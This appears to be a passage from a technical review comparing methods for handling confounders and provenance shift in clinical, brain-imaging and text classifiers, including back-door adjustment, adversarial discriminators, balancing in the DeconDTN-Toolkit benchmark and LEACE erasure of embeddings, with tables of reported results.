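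Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, applied the formula to clinical notes. The confounder was the institution, so it was the same variable as the domain label and was always recorded. They tried to detect documented drug abuse in 4,405 descriptions of patients' social history. Drug abuse was documented in 41.1% of the 2,528 notes on chronic pain patients at the University of Washington and 19.8% of the 1,877 notes on intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III, a public hospital database. Ding and colleagues think this gap mostly reflects how the notes were sampled for annotation, so there is little reason for a classifier to rely on it.

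They used logistic regression with the institution as an added feature:

$$\log\frac{P(y{=}1\mid x,c)}{P(y{=}0\mid x,c)}=\beta_0+\beta^\top x+\gamma_c$$

One version of $x$ recorded which words appeared in the note. The other was a vector of 384 numbers from Sentence-BERT, a pretrained language model. Ding and colleagues entered the institution as 10 instead of 1. A larger input needs a smaller coefficient for the same effect, so the penalty on large coefficients shrinks the institution's estimated effect less.

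Each training set had 2,000 notes, with positive rates of 50% at Washington and 20% in MIMIC. Each test set had 500 notes and kept the overall positive rate and the mix of institutions fixed, but varied the ratio of the MIMIC rate to the Washington rate. This ratio was 0.4 in training. At a ratio of 1, the institution does not help predict the label, and above 1 the association reverses. The experiments covered 1,287 combinations of this ratio and the mix of institutions, with five random samples each. The performance measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every positive note ranks above every negative one.

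| Text representation | Change in score from adjustment, ratio below 0.4 | Change in score from adjustment, high ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Words present | −0.01 to −0.02 | +0.02 to +0.04 |
| Sentence-BERT | −0.01 to −0.02 | +0.04 to +0.06 |

With word features, the adjusted model scored between 0.90 and 0.94 across the settings shown in the paper, and the ordinary model between 0.87 and 0.95. Adjustment made performance steadier but slightly lowered it when the shift favoured the ordinary model. One would expect this one-sided benefit, although Ding and colleagues say it raises questions about where the method applies. Below a ratio of 0.4, Washington notes are even more likely to be positive, relative to MIMIC notes, than they were in training, so a model that recognises the institution from the text has an advantage.

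Even with adjustment, the Sentence-BERT models remained more sensitive to the shift than the word models. Ding and colleagues suggest that logistic regression may be too limited for these vectors. Another possible reason is that each number in a Sentence-BERT vector can mix signs of drug abuse with signs of the institution, which a last-layer regression can't separate.

Both institutions supplied training and test notes, so the study concerns a change in how often each institution's notes are positive. A third institution would have no coefficient of its own, and averaging over the first two doesn't determine how the model should interpret unfamiliar abbreviations or templates. *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, a later benchmark of shifts between sources by some of the same researchers, recommends back-door adjustment for classifiers that are sensitive to them, but its main table of results omits the method.

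### What a new hospital needs

An unbiased effect doesn't always give the best predictions. In the linear example, suppose the noise has variance 1 and a new hospital has the same distribution of $x$ and $c$, but the confounder's own effect on the label differs from its training value of 1. The table gives the mean squared error of each predictor.

| Predictor | Effect still 1 | Effect 0 | Effect −1 |
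|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $1.5x$ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Confounder subtracted afterwards, $1.5e$ | 5.25 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| Constrained to be independent of $c$, $0$ | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Adjusted and averaged, $x$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Using each patient's confounder, $x+c$ | 1 | 2 | 5 |

If nothing changes after training, the bias is useful because the extra slope captures part of what the confounder contributes. The adjusted predictor does better than the ordinary one only if the confounder's effect falls below half its training strength. If the effect reverses, subtraction gives the lowest error of the five predictors despite its wrong slope, because the confounder's effect through $x$ and its direct effect cancel out.

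An unbiased estimate of the input's effect on the label is most useful when that effect should hold at a new hospital but the confounder's own effect may not. It also lets a developer replace $P(c)$, the confounder's distribution, with the new hospital's distribution, which Pfeuffer and colleagues recommend if that distribution is known. A researcher who wants to know what a brain scan contributes to a diagnosis needs this estimate even if another model predicts better.

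Whether to keep the mediated part is a separate decision. Age may change the structure of the brain, which in turn may raise the risk of disease. If this happens everywhere, removing everything that age predicts discards real evidence. In a fairness application, the developer might want to exclude that same information. Pfeuffer and colleagues suggest removing the mediated effects of some confounders and only adjusting for others.

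Decorrelating predictions from the confounder is enough if the predictor keeps sufficient signal and the developer doesn't need to interpret its slope. When the label causes the input, the predictions need to be independent of the source among examples with the same label. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* includes a proof that a counterfactually invariant predictor, which satisfies this condition, has the same average loss however the link between source and label changes, as long as the label's overall frequency stays fixed. This makes the loss predictable, though it may be higher than another model's.

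Sometimes an ordinary model needs no correction. In *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022) predicted age from brain activity in 9,302 UK Biobank participants, with head movement in the scanner as the confounder. The ordinary model's average error was 4.82 years. When they used a regression fitted on the training data to subtract the effect of movement from the inputs, the error rose to 8.23 years, worse than the 7.12 years of models trained on shuffled ages. Movement and age shared so much of the signal that subtracting the effect of movement also removed the signal for age.

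They then left the inputs unchanged and selected test participants among whom age and movement were unrelated. The error in predicting age was 5.08 years, compared with 7.26 for shuffled ages, so the model had learned much more than movement. In a smaller dataset, they predicted scores on a reasoning test, with age as the confounder. Among test participants whose scores were unrelated to age, the average error was 4.31 points, compared with 4.60 for shuffled scores, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A developer with a recorded confounder can run this check before changing the model, provided the data include enough people who don't follow the usual relationship between the confounder and the label.

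## Direct comparisons of out-of-distribution accuracy

To choose a method, a developer needs to know how much each one improves accuracy at a new hospital when everything else stays the same. The gains reported for individual methods can't be compared this way, because each research group picked its own data, baseline and way of choosing settings.

### What a fair test needs

The cleanest experiment would train the same network in four ways, using the weights $\lambda$ for the domain discriminator and $\mu$ for the confounder discriminator:

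| Training | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| Domain discriminator only | above 0 | 0 |
| Confounder discriminator only | 0 | above 0 |
| Both discriminators | above 0 | above 0 |

Comparing the domain discriminator alone with both discriminators shows what the confounder discriminator adds to domain-adversarial training. The other two rows show whether the domain discriminator helps.

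Researchers comparing these methods would have to deliberately vary the link between confounder and label, because a confounder that predicts the label equally well everywhere does no harm, and removing it can only lower accuracy. They would also have to test on a domain that supplied no training data. A new hospital differs in many ways, and a method that works when the confounder's correlation with the label reverses between hospitals seen in training may not work with an unfamiliar scanner.

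Tuning can produce a false gain. Suppose the settings of a method make no difference, and its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 16 runs will then score about 3.5 points above the average run. If a researcher tries 16 settings of a new method on the test domain and compares the best with a single run of the old one, the new method will appear about 3.5 points better even if the two are equally good. Every method therefore needs the same number of trials, and the researcher has to say beforehand which data will be used to choose between them.

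Repeated runs show how much of a difference in accuracy is due to chance in training, but they don't reduce the error from a small test set. With 300 test scans and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 2.3 percentage points. A single new hospital is also just one example of how hospitals can differ, however many scans it supplies.

None of the studies compared here, including those from 2025 and 2026, ran the ablation that adds only the confounder discriminator. Dinsdale and colleagues hid both scanner and sex, but used only the scanner discriminator when they tested on an unseen dataset. Leming and colleagues tested confounder discriminators at unseen hospitals without a domain discriminator. Jiang and colleagues trained both kinds of classifier together, but their abstract reports no ablation.

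### DomainBed

DomainBed was an early attempt to make such comparisons fair. On all its datasets, including Colored MNIST, it holds out one domain at a time, so the test domain is new to the network. It tries the same number of random hyperparameter settings for every method and treats the rule for choosing among them as part of the result.

Only the Colored MNIST comparisons varied a known confounder. In PACS and OfficeHome, the domains differ mainly in visual style, so there is little misleading correlation for a method to remove. Results on these datasets can show that a method does harm or that it helps with a change of style, but they provide little evidence about confounding.

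Domain-adversarial training and related methods did not stand out there. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* reports that an ordinary network trained on balanced groups outperformed the earlier state of the art on average, and that the specialised methods' gains over that network were too small to matter much. In Wang and colleagues' results, CORAL beat ordinary training by 0.9 points, which gives a fair idea of the size of these gains.

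DomainBed's baseline for ordinary training draws equally from every training domain in each batch, whereas many earlier baselines pooled the data. Dinsdale and colleagues found that weighting the scanners equally produced half of the apparent benefit of their scanner discriminator on UK Biobank. The stronger, balanced baseline may explain why some earlier gains disappeared in DomainBed, although in later tests on text the effect of balanced batches was small and went in both directions.

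Later work on the same suite turned to how developers choose between trained networks. For example, Li and colleagues tripled the accuracy of ordinary training on the reversed colours just by balancing the validation data. In their tests, CLIP did almost perfectly on PACS but little better than guessing on Colored MNIST, so a high average on DomainBed is weak evidence that a method handles confounders.

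### Changing the link between source and label

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (DeconDTN is short for "Deconfounding Deep Transformer Networks") reverses this design. It extends DomainBed's code to text and varies the link between confounder and label in precise steps, but every source in the test data also appears in the training data.

Its subject is provenance shift, which occurs when the frequency of the label at a given source changes after training:

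$$P_{\text{train}}(y\mid d)\neq P_{\text{test}}(y\mid d)$$

The source $d$ affects both the text and the label, so it is both the domain and the confounder. Suppose a hospital collects training notes by looking for patients likely to have a drug problem, then deploys the classifier on all its patients. The notes in deployment still read like that hospital's notes, but far fewer of them mention drug abuse.

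A short formula shows how this hurts a classifier. Let $x_u$ be the features of a text that don't depend on the label, such as a local abbreviation. Then

$$P(y\mid x_u)=\sum_d P(y\mid d)\,P(d\mid x_u)$$

The abbreviation predicts the label only because it indicates which hospital a note came from. Suppose 95% of notes with the abbreviation come from one hospital, and the positive rate is 80% there and 20% at the other hospital. A note with the abbreviation then has a 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20% = 77% chance of being positive. If the two rates swap, the chance drops to 23%. The classifier's error is so large because the abbreviation still identifies the hospital equally well after the swap.

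The training objective that follows is class-conditional invariance across sources, not the marginal invariance that domain-adversarial training pursues.

#### The protocol

The experiments used BERT and six datasets. In three, the confounder was a source: the institution that wrote a clinical note (SHAC), a patient's route of admission (MIMIC-Location), and the collection a possibly hateful post came from (HateSpeech). In the other three, it was an attribute: the patient's sex (MIMIC-SubpopBench), whether an online comment mentioned Black people (Civilcomments), and whether a pair of sentences came from fiction (MultiNLI).

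The researchers subsampled each dataset so that the two labels were equally common, as were the two values of the confounder, but about 20% of examples were positive at one confounder value and 80% at the other. In the main test they swapped these rates, so a classifier that used only the confounder would be right about 80% of the time in training and 20% in the test. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, picked the one that did best on validation data with the same correlation as the training data, and ran it with five random seeds.

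The score is worst-group accuracy, on which random guessing would get about 0.5. The groups appear to be the two values of the confounder. If each group were a combination of confounder and label, the scores wouldn't depend on how the test set was sampled, but the reported scores do.

| Method | SHAC | MIMIC-Location | HateSpeech | MIMIC-SubpopBench | MultiNLI | Civilcomments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
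| Ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Domain-adversarial | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Class-conditional adversarial | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| LISA | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Balancing by repeating examples | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
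| Balancing by discarding examples | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Domain-adversarial training averaged 0.57 on the source datasets, the same as ordinary training, and 0.34 on the attribute datasets, where ordinary training averaged 0.38. Balancing by discarding examples averaged 0.65 on the source datasets and 0.62 on the attribute datasets, even though it used less data. At rates of 20% and 80%, making the four combinations of confounder and label equal in size leaves 40% of the training texts. LISA, the only other method in the table to come close, trains on blends of pairs of examples that share a label or a source. A 2024 analysis by Teney and colleagues attributes some of LISA's gains to balancing that happens as a side effect of choosing the pairs, so its success here may have a similar explanation.

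#### What the adversarial scores mean

In each of these datasets, the adversary's target is the recorded confounder. On the attribute datasets, "domain-adversarial" training uses a confounder discriminator, which is trained to identify sex or fiction from the representation. The table therefore also shows that confounder discriminators didn't help, in a comparison with equal tuning and repeated runs.

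This fits the theory for the marginal version. With positive rates of 20% and 80%, full independence from the confounder limits average accuracy on the training distribution to 70%. The class-conditional version's poor performance is more surprising, because the theory recommends its target. It averaged 0.56 on the source datasets and 0.38 on the attribute datasets, about the same as ordinary training.

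One likely reason is that settings were selected on validation data with the same correlation as the training data. On MultiNLI, the chosen weight $\lambda$ rounds to 0.0 for both adversarial methods, compared with a default of 1, so the selected models barely trained against the confounder. On the source datasets, the default settings of domain-adversarial training beat all the random alternatives, so a wider search might have found better settings. Small samples may also have contributed, since SHAC provided about 1,300 training texts and MIMIC-Location about 1,000.

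With ordinary training, accuracy after the swap never came near accuracy before it, even when the researchers used the test scores themselves to choose when to stop. Worst-group accuracy on in-distribution data also did not predict which of five runs would do best after the shift. The strength of the shift predicted the score much better, explaining 86% to 97% of its variation on the three source datasets. Much of this relationship is arithmetic, because accuracy at one source is an average over its positive and negative texts and so changes steadily as their proportions change. It is still useful, since a developer can measure before deployment how steeply a classifier's accuracy falls as the shift grows.

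#### What balancing improved

The absolute scores were low. On MIMIC-Location, no method reached 0.5. On MIMIC-SubpopBench, where the task was to predict death in hospital, balancing raised the score from 0.28 to 0.51. The first score is near the 0.20 that predicting from sex alone would give, and the second is about what random guessing would give.

A second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, helps explain the gain. On the attribute datasets, balancing by discarding raised it from 0.51 to 0.71 when the researchers ranked all the texts together. When they ranked the texts within each value of the confounder and averaged the results, it was 0.69 for both ordinary training and balancing. On the source datasets, balancing raised the pooled figure from 0.69 to 0.76, while the within-value average went from 0.74 to 0.73.

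So the balanced networks were hardly better at telling positive notes from negative ones within the same source. Balancing mostly removed the higher scores that ordinary training had given to every text from the source with more positives. This suggests that ordinary training had learned the genuine evidence about as well, but also used the source to make predictions. In such a case, balancing would help a developer who applies a single cut-off to several hospitals a lot, but would do little for one who only ranks patients within one hospital.

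In separate runs, back-door adjustment did badly with BERT, scoring 0.52 on SHAC against 0.83 for ordinary training, and 0.38 against 0.51 on Civilcomments. It was clearly better only on MIMIC-SubpopBench, with 0.39 against 0.28. The back-door adjustment runs used default settings while the ordinary networks were tuned, and the method wasn't designed for networks in which every layer is still being trained.

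All six tests use a confounder with two values and shift its correlation with the label in one direction from one starting point. They show that balancing is a strong baseline when the correlation between a recorded confounder and the label changes, but not how any of these methods would perform on notes from a third institution.

### Fixed representations from pretrained models

The adjustment looked better in an earlier study by some of the same researchers. In *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) asked whether representations from large pretrained models already protect a classifier against this kind of shift. This seemed possible because such models are trained on far more varied text than any two hospitals can supply.

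They kept the task, the logistic regression and the varying ratio of positive rates from their study of back-door adjustment on clinical notes. They added vectors from Llama 2, a 2023 language model, to that study's word lists and Sentence-BERT vectors, and fitted a line to the resulting scores. A slope of zero means that the shift does not affect the scores.

When 20% of all notes were positive, the slope's magnitude was 0.035 for Sentence-BERT, 0.016 for the word list and 0.012 for the smallest Llama 2 model. At 72% positive, the figures were 0.028, 0.016 and 0.013. Pretraining had not removed the problem. Llama 2 was more stable than Sentence-BERT, but only slightly more stable than the word list, which uses no text beyond the training notes.

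Back-door adjustment reduced the slope for Sentence-BERT from 0.035 to 0.005 in the setting with 20% positives. The reduction was smaller for Llama 2, whose slope was already lower. Ding and colleagues did not test an adversarial method, and their training notes again came from both institutions. The contrast with the BERT results suggests that adjustment works better when the representation is fixed, which fits Pfeuffer and colleagues' advice to refit only the last layer.

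### A confounder discriminator against altered brain scans

Generating the missing examples can also break the link between confounder and label. Pombo, Gray and colleagues (2023), in *Equitable modelling of brain imaging by counterfactual augmentation*, built CounterSynth, a network that changes a brain scan so that the person looks older, younger or of the other sex. It deforms the image smoothly, moving tissue without changing its brightness, so signs of disease that appear as bright or dark patches should survive. On scans altered to change apparent age, a separate classifier still identified the person's sex correctly 97.6% of the time, compared with 99.2% on real scans.

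They compared networks trained on such scans with CF-Net, the confounder discriminator from Zhao and colleagues. The networks had to predict whether someone in UK Biobank was in the top quarter for white matter hyperintensities, bright patches that become more common with age. Age was the confounder. In one set of experiments, older people made up only 1%, 10% or 25% of the training data, and in another, younger people did.

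On the rare group, CF-Net did no better than ordinary training at 1%. At 10% and 25%, it helped when older people were rare but not when younger people were. The altered scans improved results at every percentage, whichever age group was rare. CF-Net's scores appear only as points on radar charts, so the size of the differences is hard to determine.

The failure at 1% occurred because the training data then contained only 52 older people, too few for a discriminator to learn the varied ways age appears in scans. An encoder can only learn to remove information that the discriminator detects. CounterSynth had learned about ageing from 15,000 other participants. This is a practical advantage, since unlabelled scans are often available, but it also means that the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of altering scans from the benefit of learning from twice as many people. Pombo and colleagues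 also describe searching for the best settings of a competing method, group distributionally robust optimisation, but don't mention such a search for CF-Net.

In a further experiment, Pombo and colleagues came closer to testing an unseen domain. They trained a network to estimate age from women's scans only and tested it on men, where its average error was 5.14 years. Training with women's scans altered to look male reduced that error to 3.89 years and barely changed the error for women. They did not test CF-Net, because its published code can't predict a number. The generator that altered the scans had been trained on scans of men, so men were new to the age network but not to the system as a whole. All the scans came from UK Biobank, so the experiment did not test accuracy on a new scanner or hospital.

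### Erasing the source from document embeddings

The clearest success from simply removing source information is on a task without a trained classifier. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, studied embeddings, vectors that pretrained models compute so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Researchers use the distances between embeddings to group documents by topic or to find texts about the same event, but these distances also reflect where a text came from. When a political scientist groups a mix of senators' tweets and bill summaries by topic, many of the groups contain almost only tweets or almost only bill summaries.

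They removed the source with LEACE, a method from 2023 that needs no adversary. It looks for the linear map $P$ that changes the embeddings $z$ as little as possible while leaving no correlation with the source $d$:

$$\min_P\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|Pz-z\|^2\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Cov}(Pz,\,d)=0$$

The solution has an exact formula, so there is no convergence to fail. Once it is applied, no linear classifier can predict the source from the embedding better than one that ignores the embedding, though a nonlinear classifier might.

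The table gives results for multilingual E5-base, one of the ten models they tested. Purity measures how consistently the documents in each group share one topic. Recall is the share of documents whose nearest neighbour is the matching document from the other source or in the other language.

| Task | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping bills and newspaper articles | Purity | 0.240 | 0.375 |
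| Grouping bills, articles and executive orders | Purity | 0.212 | 0.346 |
| Matching court summaries, LexisNexis and Wikipedia | Recall | 0.188 | 0.341 |
| Matching Swiss court summaries, German and French | Recall | 0.178 | 0.748 |
| Matching Swiss court summaries, French and Italian | Recall | 0.821 | 0.979 |

The improvement was largest where the source or language dominated the embeddings. Across the matching tasks, the percentage gain in recall had a correlation of 0.79 with the share of variation along the strongest direction.

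To check for damage, Fan and colleagues then took maps fitted to the bills and articles, or to the court summaries, and applied them to embeddings of unrelated legal and news texts from a standard benchmark. Scores for search and for judging similarity stayed about the same, so the maps did no harm out of distribution but brought no general gain. This is expected, because a map that erases the difference between two sources removes only one direction out of several hundred.

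#### Why removal is enough here

In the document tasks, the source is itself the confounder, so the limit $H(c\mid d)$ on what can survive removal is zero.

The task is also easier because no classifier learns a link between source and label, so training does not reward encoding the source in some other form. Removing the source from the distances is enough. For example, embeddings of court case summaries might have two coordinates, one for the subject of the case and one for the language, with German at +1 and French at −1. A German summary and its French translation are 2 apart, while two German summaries of slightly different cases might be 0.5 apart. A search for the translation therefore returns the other German summary. Removing the language coordinate reduces the distance to the translation to zero, so the search finds it.

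Erasure works so well here because the Swiss courts publish the same cases in each language. If the mix of topics differs between sources, erasing the source also distorts information about topic. When a linear function of the embedding identifies the source exactly, LEACE amounts to subtracting each source's average embedding. Suppose 80% of the documents from source A and 20% of those from source B are about immigration, and a topic coordinate is 1 for immigration and 0 otherwise. After subtracting the averages of 0.8 and 0.2, an immigration document has the value 0.2 if it comes from A and 0.8 if it comes from B, while a document from B about something else has the value −0.2. The immigration document from A is now closer to the unrelated document than to the immigration document from B.

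This conflict also limits marginal invariance when disease rates differ. Fan and colleagues assume in their model that content and source are uncorrelated, and acknowledge that the projection can distort the content when they are correlated. Their gains on bills and newspapers, whose topics surely differ somewhat, indicate that the benefit can outweigh the distortion.

Removal also needs good labels for the source. Erasing the outlet did not help with English news from dozens of outlets, many with only a few articles. Automatically generated features, used in place of missing labels, did not help either. Huang and colleagues had earlier reported mixed results using LEACE to remove language information in a search task with short queries.

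### The studies side by side

The next table compares these results with those of earlier studies. Changes are relative to ordinary training or the untreated representation unless a row names another baseline. Of the studies in the table, only Leming and colleagues' both trained discriminators for recorded confounders and tested at sites absent from the training data, and it found no gain when all test scans were taken together. Kaur and colleagues' study found the table's largest gain on an unseen domain, using an artificial dataset.

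| Study and method | Confounder recorded | Test domain unseen | Change | Size of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, domain discriminator on Colored MNIST | Not used | Yes | −0.5 points | 3 held-out domains |
| Dinsdale and colleagues, scanner discriminator (baseline weights scanners equally) | Scanner is the domain | Yes | Error 1.18 and 0.12 years lower, 0.04 higher | 3 held-out datasets |
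| Leming and colleagues, eleven confounders hidden | Yes | For some of the test scans | 0 points | 3,948 scans |
| Kaur and colleagues, independence penalty | Yes | Yes | +39.5 points | 1 artificial dataset |
| Zhao and colleagues, CF-Net for HIV, matched for age | Yes | No | +5.8 points | Drawn from 345 people |
| Pombo and colleagues, CF-Net | Yes | No | None at 1%; above that, a gain in one direction only | 2,000 people per run |
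| *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, adversary for the source | Yes | No | 0.00 in worst-group accuracy | 3 datasets, 5 runs |
| *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, adversary for an attribute | Yes | No | −0.04 in worst-group accuracy | 3 datasets, 5 runs |
| *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, balancing by discarding | Yes | No | +0.08 (source) and +0.24 (attribute) | 6 datasets, 5 runs |
| Ding and colleagues, back-door adjustment of Sentence-BERT | Yes | No | Slope from 0.035 to 0.005 | 1 of several settings |
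| Fan and colleagues, linear erasure | Yes | Only in the check for harm | Recall +0.57 for German and French; no loss on unrelated texts | 3,808 court summaries |
| Wang and colleagues, Causal Balancing | No, inferred | Yes | +1.6 points; +0.5 without Colored MNIST | 7 datasets |
| Bellot and van der Schaar, gradient penalty | No, age deleted | Yes | +4.6 points | 1 held-out medical study |
| Kumar and colleagues, adversaries for topic | No, inferred | Yes | +2.1 points on essays, −2.8 on Reddit | 8 essay prompts; 1 set of forums |
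| Prashant and colleagues, mixture of experts | No, proxy or several sources | No, new mix of groups | +0.3 to +10.6 points | 5 census tasks |
| Yu and colleagues, causal fine-tuning | No | No, correlation reversed | +7.1 to +11.4 in F1 | 3 tests, 5 runs |
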